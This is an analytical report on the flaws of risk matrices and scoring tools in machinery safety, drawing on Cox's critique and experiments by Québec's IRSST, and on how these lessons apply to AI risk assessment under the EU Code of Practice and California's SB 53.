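Cox showed that an imprecise risk matrix can be worse than nothing when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe harms tend to be less probable.

His example uses a matrix with only two classes on each axis, divided at 0.5. A hazard with low probability and low severity is a low risk, one that is high on both is a high risk, and the two mixed cells are medium. Suppose that the hazards all satisfy

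P = 0.75 − C

where P is the probability and C the severity. Four of them would be:

| Severity | Probability | Risk (P × C) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | medium |

In the "low" cell, severity lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the product of frequency and severity lies between 0.125 and 0.141. In the "medium" cells, the product is always below 0.125. So whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order. If the severities are evenly spread, the ratings differ for four pairs in nine. For the other five, the ratings are equal, and an assessor who tosses a coin will be right half the time. Using the matrix and tossing a coin for ties therefore ranks 28 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin every time.

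The same matrix works well when probability and severity are positively correlated. If every hazard's probability equalled its severity, each hazard would land in the "low" or the "high" cell, and every hazard rated "high" would be a larger risk than every hazard rated "low".

Talbot correctly objects that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 matrix. His argument that negative correlation is a challenge for every method of assessment is less convincing, because anyone who had the probabilities and severities as numbers could multiply them and rank the risks correctly.

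Negative correlation between frequency and severity is probably common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that safety work produces it by making the most serious accidents rarer. General-purpose AI seems to follow the same pattern, since wrong answers are common and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened.

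Vatanpour and colleagues also tested Cox's warning on real data. They took twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, with frequencies from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996, and placed them on a matrix with five classes of severity and six of frequency. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, where −1 is the strongest possible. Even so, the infections rated "medium" were larger risks than those rated "low". A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the twelve infections. One of these invented infections, with a risk of 0.21, was rated "medium", while the real TT virus, with a risk of 3, was rated "low".

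The researchers concluded that Cox's problem exists but has limited practical scope, and that health authorities should use a matrix to inform decisions, not to determine them. The study covered only twelve infections, and the severities were the researchers' own judgements, in steps of ten. It shows that a negative correlation between frequency and severity need not reverse a matrix's rankings, but it doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

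### One death and a million deaths

A risk matrix can put risks of very different sizes in the same cell, which Cox calls *range compression*. In the blood study, the infections rated "low" had risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

ISO's example matrix compresses severity most in its highest class, "catastrophic", which covers "death or permanent disabling injury or illness". One death and a million deaths both fall in this class, so the matrix can rank two disasters in the wrong order. It rates a likely accident that kills one person as a "high" risk, but an unlikely one that kills a million as only "medium".

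This hardly matters for the lathe robot, whose arm can reach only one or two people. Stopping the scale at a single death makes sense for factory machines, because designers have no reason to distinguish accidents that their machines cannot cause. But the same scale could not distinguish a chatbot that contributes to one death from one that helps someone start an epidemic.

Other industries have similar catch-all classes. Thomas and colleagues describe an oil-industry matrix whose top class begins at losses of 20 million dollars. According to JPT, this matrix would put such a loss in the same class as one of 50 billion dollars, roughly what BP lost from its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

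The top frequency class can cause the same problem. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated on an American military risk matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as "frequent", so only the size of each spill affects the rating, and the one-ounce leak is rated "medium" while the ten-pound leak is rated "high". But over a week the one-ounce leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other.

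The usual remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which each class is a fixed multiple of the one before, typically ten times as large. Levine (2012) found in *Improving risk matrices* that such scales better separate hazards whose risks differ widely. Extending a severity scale from one death to a million would take six more tenfold classes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that a single cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk, because probability and severity can each vary by a factor of ten within it.

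Logarithmic classes also limit the reversals. Suppose a matrix rates hazards by the diagonal they fall on, so that each step up in rating means ten times the risk. Hazards two or more steps apart are then always in the right order. Hazards one step apart can be reversed, but this is infrequent. If each hazard is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell on the logarithmic scale, the order is wrong only when four random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 3, which has a 1 in 24 chance. The infections in the blood study were on logarithmic scales, which may be one reason the real data showed no reversal.

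In 2015, the safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm recommended using logarithmic scales and making sure that the rating never falls as probability or severity rises. He also suggested replacing the cells with a continuous diagram that plots each hazard as a point. Similar hazards that a matrix would put in different cells would then appear close together. Assessors would still have to estimate each hazard's probability and severity, and the uncertainty in those estimates is hard to show. The Ministry of Defence suggests using error bars.

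None of these remedies helps much if the severity scale has no upper limit and the probability is unknown. ISO's bottom row, "remote", means "so unlikely as to be near zero". The cell for remote catastrophes therefore includes both a one-in-a-million chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths. The second is an expected ten deaths, which is worse than the certain death of one person. Under weak consistency, such a cell can be neither red nor green. ISO rates it "low", although nobody can tell from the cell whether a risk in it is low or high.

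### Adding and multiplying grades

Many tools turn grades into numbers and calculate with them. Krisper explains why this is a problem using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the places in a race, which don't show whether the winner finished a second or a minute ahead. An *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has meaningful differences, so people can add and subtract. Saying that one value is twice another makes sense only on a *ratio* scale, such as weight or probability. Grades such as "slight" and "serious" are still ordinal when they are labelled 1 and 2.

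Engineers often multiply such grades in *failure mode and effects analysis*, a method for examining the ways each part of a system can fail. They grade severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and call the product the "risk priority number". Practitioners know that multiplying the grades is questionable. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses the method for radiotherapy checks, states that the multiplication lacks formal validity and that a higher number does not always mean a higher risk.

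The choice of calculation can determine which risk ranks first. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) compares two imaginary germs a terrorist might use, each graded from 1 to 6 on how easy it is to obtain, how easily it spreads and how much harm it does. Germ A scores 3, 3 and 6, and germ B scores 4 on all three. If the grades are replaced with words, with 3 and 4 as "medium" and 6 as "high", A looks worse. Adding the grades gives 12 for both. Multiplying them gives 54 for A and 64 for B, so B looks worse.

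Addition can be a legitimate substitute for multiplication, but only if the scores are logarithms:

log(P × C) = log P + log C

The International Maritime Organization's matrix for ships uses this principle. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the matrix adds a frequency index to a severity index, and the sum can represent the logarithm of the risk. An accident with a frequency of 5 and a severity of 2 gets the same total as one with a frequency of 3 and a severity of 4. If each point represents a factor of ten, the second accident is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, so the two risks are equal.

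The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, also adds its grades for severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation. The total can reach 10, and each point from 7 upwards brings a stricter safety level. Krisper describes the three scales as logarithmic, but the steps are uneven. Exposure goes from "a few times a year" to "once a month or more often" and then straight to "almost every drive". An uneven step can add a lot of development work, since according to Krisper one level less can halve the effort.

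ISO's hybrid tool for machinery adds scores for frequency (Fr), the probability of the hazardous event (Pr) and avoidance (Av). The frequency scores are fairly close to logarithms, at least below the top score, because the boundaries between them are a day, two weeks and a year, which differ by factors of 14 and 26. The other two scores don't follow the same scale. If each avoidance point also represented a factor of about 20, the four points between "likely" and "impossible" avoidance would make harm 160,000 times more probable. Yet in ISO's example of likely avoidance, a worker would escape contact "in most cases", so making avoidance impossible could make harm perhaps ten or a hundred times more probable.

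The probability score has a worse problem. The lathe robot had a total of 13, with Pr = 3 for a controller that can fail. Suppose its owner replaced the controller with one that never fails, which ISO scores as 1. Compare this with another robot whose controller can fail, but which a worker approaches only once a month:

- Lathe robot with the perfect controller: Fr 5 + Pr 1 + Av 5 = 11
- Robot visited once a month: Fr 3 + Pr 3 + Av 5 = 11

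The tool puts both in the same class, although the first robot cannot make a false start. Multiplying probabilities gives zero if any of them is zero, but adding scores cannot reproduce this, because zero has no logarithm and so no finite score can represent it. A lenient assessor could read "never fails" as "almost never fails", but would still need to know how rare "almost never" is to decide how many points to deduct.

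Thomas and colleagues found another oddity in scores that people multiply. Most of the 30 oil and gas papers gave higher numbers to worse outcomes, but five gave lower ones. This should make no difference, like numbering the floors of a building from the top. Take two hazards on a five-point scale:

| | Higher score is worse | Lower score is worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard A** | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
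| **Hazard B** | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| **Comes first** | A | B |

In a drilling example from Bratvold, described in Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, reversing the scoring scale changed whether "severe losses" took priority over preventing a blowout, even though the hazards were the same. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them avoids this problem, since sums keep their order when the scale is reversed. Small changes to the boundaries between classes could also reorder the risks, and Thomas and colleagues found no established rule for setting those boundaries.

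When a score weights probability and severity, the choice of weights can change which risk ranks higher. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores equal 0.4 times the probability grade plus 0.6 times the severity grade. Wall found no explanation of these weights. With them, a highly likely catastrophe scores 4.0 and an almost certain serious harm scores 3.8. If the weights were swapped, the catastrophe would still score 4.0, but the serious harm would score 4.2.

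### Scenarios in place of a product

Multiplying real probabilities by real severities would avoid the problems with grades, but the product may still give a decision-maker too little information. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence" because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer "probability and consequence".

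Their definition gives each scenario *s* a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

To draw this as a curve, the analyst lists the scenarios in order of damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. The example below uses an invented robot with three possible accidents, at most one of which can happen in a year. A death counts as 6,000 lost working days.

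| Scenario | Lost days | Probability per year | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2101 |
| Fracture | 50 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| Death | 6,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.3 lost days a year. A robot that could only cause a two-day sprain, with a probability of 0.65, would have the same expected harm. The last column shows how the two robots differ. The chance of losing 50 days or more is about 1 in 100 for the first and zero for the second. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk and its average as only one fact about it. Different kinds of damage, such as deaths and financial losses, can have separate axes, so describing the risk does not require putting a dollar value on a life.

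Wall argues that Kaplan and Garrick's triplet needs a fourth element, the decision-maker's preferences, and that the colours of a matrix are meaningless if someone other than the decision-maker chose them. In his example of earthquake damage, the same cost forecast is a significant risk for an owner who regards anything above 20 units as a loss, but not for one whose limit is 28. According to Wall, Kaplan and Garrick deliberately left preferences out because they wanted the public to settle such questions through politics.

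Kaplan and Garrick's approach also deals openly with missing data. They use *frequency* for the result of repeated trials and *probability* for a degree of belief. An analyst who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Analysts can therefore give a probability to something that has never happened, though that probability is only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on. They can also show uncertainty about a frequency by drawing a family of curves instead of a single one.

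A list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Critics of a famous American study of nuclear reactor accidents worried about scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding a category, "other", with its own probability, estimated partly from the fact that no such accident has happened so far. They added that incompleteness is no argument against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too.

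This reply is fair, but some lists are much more incomplete than others. Woodworkers have used spindle moulders for generations, so a new type of accident on one would be surprising. For a general-purpose AI model, whose uses nobody can list in advance, the "other" category might hold most of the risk. Kaplan and Garrick's method would at least make the analyst write down a figure for that category.

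### How much the faults matter

The mathematics doesn't refute ISO's defence that a disciplined process matters more than precise results. A team that goes through a machine task by task may find that a guard is missing, and fitting one will protect people whether the team rated the hazard "medium" or "high". Pickering and Cowley draw a similar lesson from their criticism and suggest moving effort from assessing risks to controlling them. They mention Swedish guidance from the 1980s that recommended a detailed assessment mainly when no control measure was immediately obvious.

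Critics also differ on what to do instead. Krisper wants assessors to replace matrices with estimates that include ranges and probability distributions. Rozell would accept a very simple numerical model, or an openly subjective judgement by experts when time is short. Cox advises only caution and careful explanation, although, as Talbot points out, some people cite him as wanting matrices abolished. Talbot adds that many successful organisations use matrices, but this is weak evidence that matrices work, since those organisations may be successful for other reasons. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

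A risk matrix can also serve as a rule for action even if it does not measure likelihood times severity. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, developed such a rule for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The rule is consistent with decision theory but not with a rating based on certainty times severity. It still depends on the matrix being an adequate model of the risk.

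Even in a better-designed matrix, a hazard's rating depends on how the analyst describes it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one accident into several. If a fire has ten equally likely causes and the analyst enters each as a separate hazard, each is a tenth as probable as the fire as a whole and drops one class on a scale where each class covers a factor of ten. The matrix rates hazards one at a time, so it cannot add their probabilities back together. The Ministry therefore recommends matrices for early, coarse sorting of hazards and advises against using one as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

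## Experiments with assessors and their tools

The mathematical case against risk matrices assumes that assessors have already put every hazard in its correct class. Only experiments can show whether they do. Most experiments on machinery risk assessment come from a research programme of the IRSST, Québec's institute for research on workplace safety. The institute had trained more than 560 people in machinery risk assessment, and Gauthier and colleagues report that groups in these sessions estimated different risks for tasks on the same machine. Paques and Gauthier cited such differences in *Une programmation thématique*, which set out the programme.

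The researchers had little earlier work to build on, as Pâques (2007) found no systematic method for comparing risk analyses under controlled conditions. Paques, Gauthier and Perez, in *Analysis and Classification of the Tools for Assessing the Risks Associated With Industrial Machines*, collected 275 documents and found 108 methods that people used, or could use, on industrial machines. More than half were matrices. Two teams, one in France and one in Canada, independently recorded the features of each method. Their records at first differed by 36 per cent, although they were only recording what the documents contained.

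Etherton, Taubitz and colleagues (2001) thought the choice of tool hardly mattered. In *Machinery Risk Assessment for Risk Reduction*, they told engineers that "the model used is not critical", since the purpose of the assessment was to reduce risk.

### Twenty situations, 31 tools

In their 2012 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues applied 31 of the tools to 20 hazardous situations taken from real workplaces. Each situation's description gave the task, the hazard, the possible harm, the worker's exposure and the chances of avoiding injury. Two teams of researchers rated the situations separately, then settled their few disagreements by discussion. This removed most of the variation between people, so the remaining differences in the ratings come mainly from the tools.

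The tools had between 2 and 15 risk levels. To compare them, the researchers divided a scale of 0 to 100 per cent into equal bands, one for each of a tool's levels, and scored each level at the top of its band. On a tool with three levels, "low" became 33.3 per cent, "medium" 66.7 and "high" 100. This assumes that risk rises in equal steps and that the highest level means the same on every tool. The tools don't justify either assumption, because their levels only rank risks.

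The scale also favours high scores on tools with few levels. A two-level tool can never score below 50 per cent, while a six-level tool can score 16.7. If the situations fell evenly across the *n* levels of a tool, its average would be

100 × (n + 1) / 2n

which is 75 per cent for two levels and about 58 for six. Gauthier and colleagues found that average risk fell as the number of levels rose from two to five, and they recommended using at least four. Part of that fall comes from their own conversion.

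However, the conversion does not explain the main result, the difference between tools. Their average scores over all 20 situations ranged from 37.5 to 91.7 per cent. The lowest average came from a graphical method with four risk levels and a severity scale that goes up to multiple deaths. The highest came from ISO's hybrid tool, which has three risk levels. Scoring the middle of each band instead of the top would change these averages to 25 and 75 per cent, still a gap of 50 points.

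Sixteen of the 20 situations received the lowest possible rating from at least one tool and the highest from at least one other. In one situation, where nobody's life was in danger, 11 tools gave their lowest rating and 4 gave their highest. The tools agreed best on the most dangerous situation, which 25 of the 31 tools rated highest.

A single choice can greatly change a result. In one scenario, a worker cutting hot panels handles them at 60 °C without gloves for five hours a day and may suffer recurrent light burns. Sixteen tools gave this scenario their highest rating, and the same number gave it to the lathe robot, which could kill. On ISO's risk graph, the burns scored 100 per cent and the robot 33.3 per cent. The researchers had classed the burns as a serious injury, although ISO's examples of slight injury include light wounds that need first aid. If they had chosen "slight", the graph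 would have put the burns in its lowest band regardless of the other answers.

Gauthier and colleagues traced many of the differences to the tools' design. ISO's risk graph has 24 possible combinations of answers, and 15 of them lead to a low index of 1 or 2. In contrast, a matrix from an Australian and New Zealand standard has 16 of its 25 cells in the top two levels. Seven tools skip a level between neighbouring cells, so a small change in one answer can move the rating by two levels. Three tools leave out the probability of the hazardous event, so fitting a more reliable controller to the lathe robot would not improve its rating on any of them.

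### Two factors or four

Twenty of the tools used only severity and the probability of harm. Another six replaced the probability of harm with exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and avoidance. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that the simple tools can be as effective as the detailed ones, because their averages were almost the same. The results for individual situations make this less convincing:

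| | Two factors (20 tools) | Four factors (6 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of all 20 situations** | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| **Situation B** | 38.7% | 68.8% |
| **Situation D** | 65.5% | 32.2% |

The two groups differ by at least 30 points on each of these situations, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel out in the average. A factory that could fix only one of the two hazards would probably choose B with a four-factor tool and D with a two-factor tool. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the four-factor tools either. Their individual averages ranged from about 50 to 92 per cent, so adding factors did not make the tools' results consistent.

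### Twenty-five practitioners

In the 2012 experiment, researchers used the tools themselves. For their 2018 study, Gauthier and colleagues recruited 25 people with work experience in machinery safety: advisers from industry associations, maintenance and safety staff, and specialised engineers. Each participant rated four of the earlier situations on 11 scales, six for severity and five for probability of harm. A session took about three hours. A researcher was present, and participants received the questionnaires in random order.

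The researchers measured agreement by the share of participants who chose the most common answer. This share averaged 83 per cent for severity, or about 21 people in 25, and 49 per cent for probability, or about 12 in 25.

Participants agreed less on probability than on severity even when the scales had the same number of levels, so the extra levels on some probability scales, which make agreement harder, are not the main cause. On four-level scales, average agreement was between 70 and 89 per cent for severity but only 47 per cent for probability. For the lathe robot, just a third of participants chose the most common answer on the four-level probability scale, compared with about a quarter if the answers had been spread as evenly as possible.

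One likely reason is that the descriptions largely indicated how severe the harm could be. The robot's description listed death as a possible harm, and most of the severity scales had a level that mentioned death. To rate probability, participants had to weigh an ordinary controller, two visits per shift, a fast arm, and a worker with his back turned, then choose a word for the result. Gauthier and colleagues do not settle on an explanation and call for more research on how people reach these judgements.

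The researchers had chosen most of the scales for their suspected flaws. Participants complained most about vague or overlapping definitions, which on some severity scales also led them to choose different levels. A scale from a railway standard mentions "minor injury" in both of its lowest levels. Only 60 per cent of participants chose the same level when the possible harm was bruises and cuts, and 56 per cent did for an automated vehicle that could cause a bruise or a simple fracture. Another scale separates "serious" from "grievous" injury, and several participants said they chose arbitrarily between the two for an amputation.

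ISO's severity scale has only two classes, slight and serious. Participants agreed completely on three of the four situations but split 60 to 40 on the automated vehicle, because a simple fracture fell between the two classes. Many disliked the scale even when they agreed on the rating, and one objected that it put a simple fracture on the same level as death.

The researchers included one probability scale that they considered free of flaws. Its six levels ranged from "highly improbable" to "highly probable" and were defined by how often harm was likely during the "life cycle". Agreement on it averaged 46 per cent, slightly lower than on any of the flawed scales. Participants did not know whether "life cycle" meant the life of the machine or some other period.

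The other four probability scales gave no period, so one assessor could estimate the chance of an accident this year and another the chance over the machine's working life. As with the meat slicer, the two figures can differ enormously. Only 3 of the 412 comments on the probability scales mentioned the missing period. This flaw is harder to catch than bad wording because assessors can answer different questions without noticing.

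In a companion study, *Validation of the impact of architectural flaws in six machine risk estimation tools*, Chinniah, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) tested complete tools with 25 machine safety experts and four situations. Four of the six tools came from the earlier set of 31, and the other two from public bodies in Québec and Britain. The study examined four suspected flaws: an uneven spread of risk levels, too much weight on one factor, jumps between levels, and matrices that react too strongly to small changes. IRSST's *Machine Safety*, which summarizes the practical experiments, reports that flaws in scales and tools can lead different people to different risk levels for the same situation and leave them dissatisfied with the tools.

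### Words and frequencies

If words such as "likely" cause so much trouble, assessors could use frequencies instead. Cardenas Gonzalez (2016), in *Étude de la définition des paramètres de probabilité utilisés dans les outils d'estimation du risque en sécurité des machines*, tested this with 37 engineers and kept the answers of 35. They estimated the probability of injury in four situations, using ten different scales for each. One situation involved a pillar drill in a university workshop and another a meat slicer in a supermarket. Three of the scales had three levels, and the share of engineers who chose the highest level depended heavily on how the scale described it:

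| Highest level on the scale | Pillar drill | Meat slicer |
|---|---|---|
| **"Very likely", with no explanation** | 20% | 51% |
| **"Very likely", explained as almost certain to happen** | 17% | 37% |
| **Once in 5 years** | 77% | 89% |

The engineers' beliefs about the drill had stayed the same, but many people would choose "once in 5 years" for an accident they would not call "very likely". The next level down on that scale was once in 25 years. Some engineers who used a five-level version commented that an accident could happen more often than once in five years. A user who treated the top level of each scale as "high probability" would get different risk ratings from the same beliefs, depending on the scale.

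Adding explanations of the verbal levels to the three-level scale reduced the average variance of the answers from 0.46 to 0.31, although answers about the meat slicer became slightly more scattered. Across the whole experiment, Cardenas Gonzalez found that figures with exponents, such as "2 × 10⁻² per year", could increase both the spread of the answers and the difficulty of choosing. Numbers remove the ambiguity of words, but people still have to understand them and know enough to choose one.

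Experiments outside machinery safety give similar results. In 1982, Ruth Beyth-Marom studied professional forecasters in one organisation, who used terms such as "probable" and "possible" in their work. Gauthier and colleagues cite her finding that even they interpreted the terms very differently. Two colleagues can therefore agree that an accident is "probable" while having different chances in mind, and a matrix would record this as agreement.

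The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public interprets the probability terms used by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent. In an experiment published in 2009, and in a later one covering 24 countries, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. This is easy to do, but it only helps people understand an existing estimate, whereas the engineers in Québec had to produce the estimate themselves.

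People may also misread the finished matrix. Holly Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, published in 2022 as *How people understand risk matrices, and how matrix design can improve their use*. A matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. When the classes rose by multiples instead of equal steps, participants understood the matrix better if its labels showed this. The logarithmic scales that reduce ranking errors in theory may therefore need such labels to benefit readers. The improved designs did not change participants' preference for reducing a risk's impact over its likelihood.

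A single assessor can also be inconsistent. Cardenas Gonzalez cites a study in which X-ray specialists judged the same cases twice, a week apart. The correlation between their two sets of judgements was 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. No such repeat test was reported for the machinery experiments, so some of the disagreement between participants may be inconsistency that would also appear if one person rated the same machine twice.

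### Agreement and accuracy

None of the machinery experiments can show which answer was right, because nobody knows the true risk in the situations. Gauthier and colleagues describe some tools as overestimating or underestimating risk, but they compare each tool with the average of all 31. If most of the tools rate a situation too high, a tool that rates it correctly will appear to underestimate the risk. The 2018 study took its reference levels from the same average, though six researchers from Canada and Britain had checked them.

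Cardenas Gonzalez used a panel of eight experts. Each marked a probability on a line from "impossible" to "certain", saw the panel's average, and then revised the estimate. For the situation with a lathe, the first estimates averaged 45 on a scale of 100, with a standard deviation of 34. After the second round he removed the highest and lowest values, which left an average of 34 and a standard deviation of 14. Part of the apparent increase in agreement therefore comes from removing the most extreme estimates.

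His results also show that assessors can agree with each other and still differ from a reference. Of the three scales in the table, the frequency scale had the lowest average variance, at 0.27, but its answers were the furthest from the panel's. For the pillar drill, the panel's average was 33 out of 100, near the border between the bottom and middle thirds of the line, while most of the engineers chose the top frequency.

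The engineers may nevertheless have been right. Suppose the panel's 33 meant a 33 per cent chance of injury over five years, the period that the engineers' own version of the line used. At a constant rate *r* per year,

0.33 = 1 − e^(−5r)

so *r* is about 0.08, or one injury every 12 to 13 years. That is closer to once in 5 years than to once in 25. On this reading, the engineers and the panel agreed about the drill, and the apparent error arose from treating the top third of a line as equivalent to the top level of a frequency scale.

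In a better test of accuracy, assessors would make estimates for a common type of machine with good injury records, without seeing the records, and their estimates would be compared with the number of injuries. This is feasible for meat slicers, but it would reveal little about the accuracy of estimates for events that have never happened.

The experiments also differ from ordinary practice. Participants worked from short written descriptions and could not inspect the machine or question the operator. In the 2018 study, participants rated individually, while ISO recommends discussion among people who know the machine. Discussion might have corrected misunderstandings, such as those caused by the missing time period, but it might also have led everyone to follow the most confident speaker, which would raise agreement without improving the estimate. The samples were small, so the exact percentages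 matter less than the large gap between severity and probability.

### What this suggests for AI

The machinery experiments did not include any risks from AI models, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Assessors of general-purpose AI would likely agree even less about probability. IRSST attributes 64,000 accidents and 100 deaths in Québec between 1999 and 2003 to hazardous machines. Even with that much experience in their field, the 25 practitioners could not agree on how likely a robot was to hit someone. An assessor estimating the chance that a chatbot will help start an epidemic has no comparable record to consult.

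The good agreement on severity may not carry over to AI either. The practitioners read what the machine could do to the worker before they chose a level. Someone assessing a general-purpose model must first decide which harm to consider, and the possibilities range from a wrong answer in a pupil's homework to many deaths. Agreement was weakest for harms in the middle of the scale, such as a simple fracture, and many harms from AI could be similarly hard to rate. An assessor might reasonably call a wrongly rejected insurance claim minor or serious, depending on what the money was for.

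A developer could make its assessors agree more by giving them only two broad classes or by choosing people who share the same assumptions, so a regulator should not take close agreement as evidence that an estimate is sound. The regulator would learn more if assessors recorded their estimates separately before discussing them and the developer reported the full range. Each estimate should also specify a period and a number of users, since experience with machinery suggests assessors may not notice when these are missing.

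Researchers could repeat the Québec experiment at little cost by giving 25 assessors the same four written AI scenarios and several scales for rating them. The results would show how much the assessors disagree and which wordings increase the disagreement, but not whose estimates are correct.

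## What AI laws and company frameworks ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows much the same steps as ISO 12100, from identifying risks to reducing them. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and companies' own safety policies use less of the method. These documents show what regulators require and what companies promise, but not whether a company's estimates are accurate or its safeguards work.

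### The Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the Code, applies to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

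A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk, which serve the same purpose as hazardous situations in ISO 12100. The Code requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". Even so, this is more than most organisations do now, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

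The company then tests the model and gathers outside information, such as incident records, forecasts and expert opinion. It uses both for risk modelling, which means tracing how something the model can do might lead to harm. For example, a model might find a flaw in hospital software, which a criminal turns into a working attack. The hospital then loses its patient records, and a patient gets the wrong drug. Each step could in principle have a probability, as in ISO's coal-mine example. The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" modelling but doesn't prescribe a method.

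Next the company must estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express the result as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, with or without numbers. The European Commission gives three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high"
- a matrix in numbers, such as "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage"

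The first example merges probability and severity into one word, so readers cannot tell what either one is. The second keeps them separate but relies on words like "unlikely", and the machinery practitioners in Québec agreed poorly on such words. The numerical matrix is the most informative, although euros are an awkward unit for deaths or a manipulated election. None of the examples includes the time period or number of users needed to interpret a percentage.

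### Deciding what is acceptable

After estimating the risk, the company compares the model with "systemic risk tiers" that it defined beforehand. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Companies may also include risk estimates in the definitions.

The Code departs most from machinery safety in how risk estimates affect decisions. On ISO's risk graph, the severity and probability classes lead directly to the index that the designer acts on. Under the Code, a company estimates probability and severity but can base its decision mainly on the model's capabilities. It must take its estimates into account and justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk and, as CSET points out, companies choose that limit themselves. They must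 choose it in advance, which makes it harder to change when a finished model is waiting for release.

The decision must include a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get round the safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, mention safety factors of four or more for fasteners on critical structures. A bolt with a factor of four can carry four times the load that engineers expect. If the dangerous tasks take an expert eight hours, an AI developer could apply the same factor by acting when a model completes tasks that take an expert two. But nobody knows whether a fourfold margin in task length is a large or a small margin in risk.

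If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary of this report or, in some cases, nothing.

The duties behind the Code have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Next Web (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties come from the AI Act, and the Code remains voluntary. The Commission could easily build a case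 against a company that made no risk assessment. If a company described its risk as "moderate", it would be using a format from the Code's examples, so a dispute would probably be about whether the method behind that rating was state of the art.

### A fixed severity in California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

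SB 53 sets a minimum severity for the harms that companies must consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both this law and the EU Code, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The model need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

With a fixed severity threshold, assessors don't have to argue over whether an outcome is "serious" or "catastrophic". OpenAI's wording is much looser on probability, since the risk has to be "foreseeable and material". American aviation rules set a maximum probability for their fixed severity. Without a maximum, two companies could agree that a model might contribute to 50 deaths and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is material.

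The words "single incident" also matter. If criminals used a chatbot to defraud a million people of $1,000 each, the total loss would be $1 billion, but each fraud would probably count as a separate incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers such cases better because it includes harm that spreads at scale.

### A five-by-five matrix for general-purpose AI

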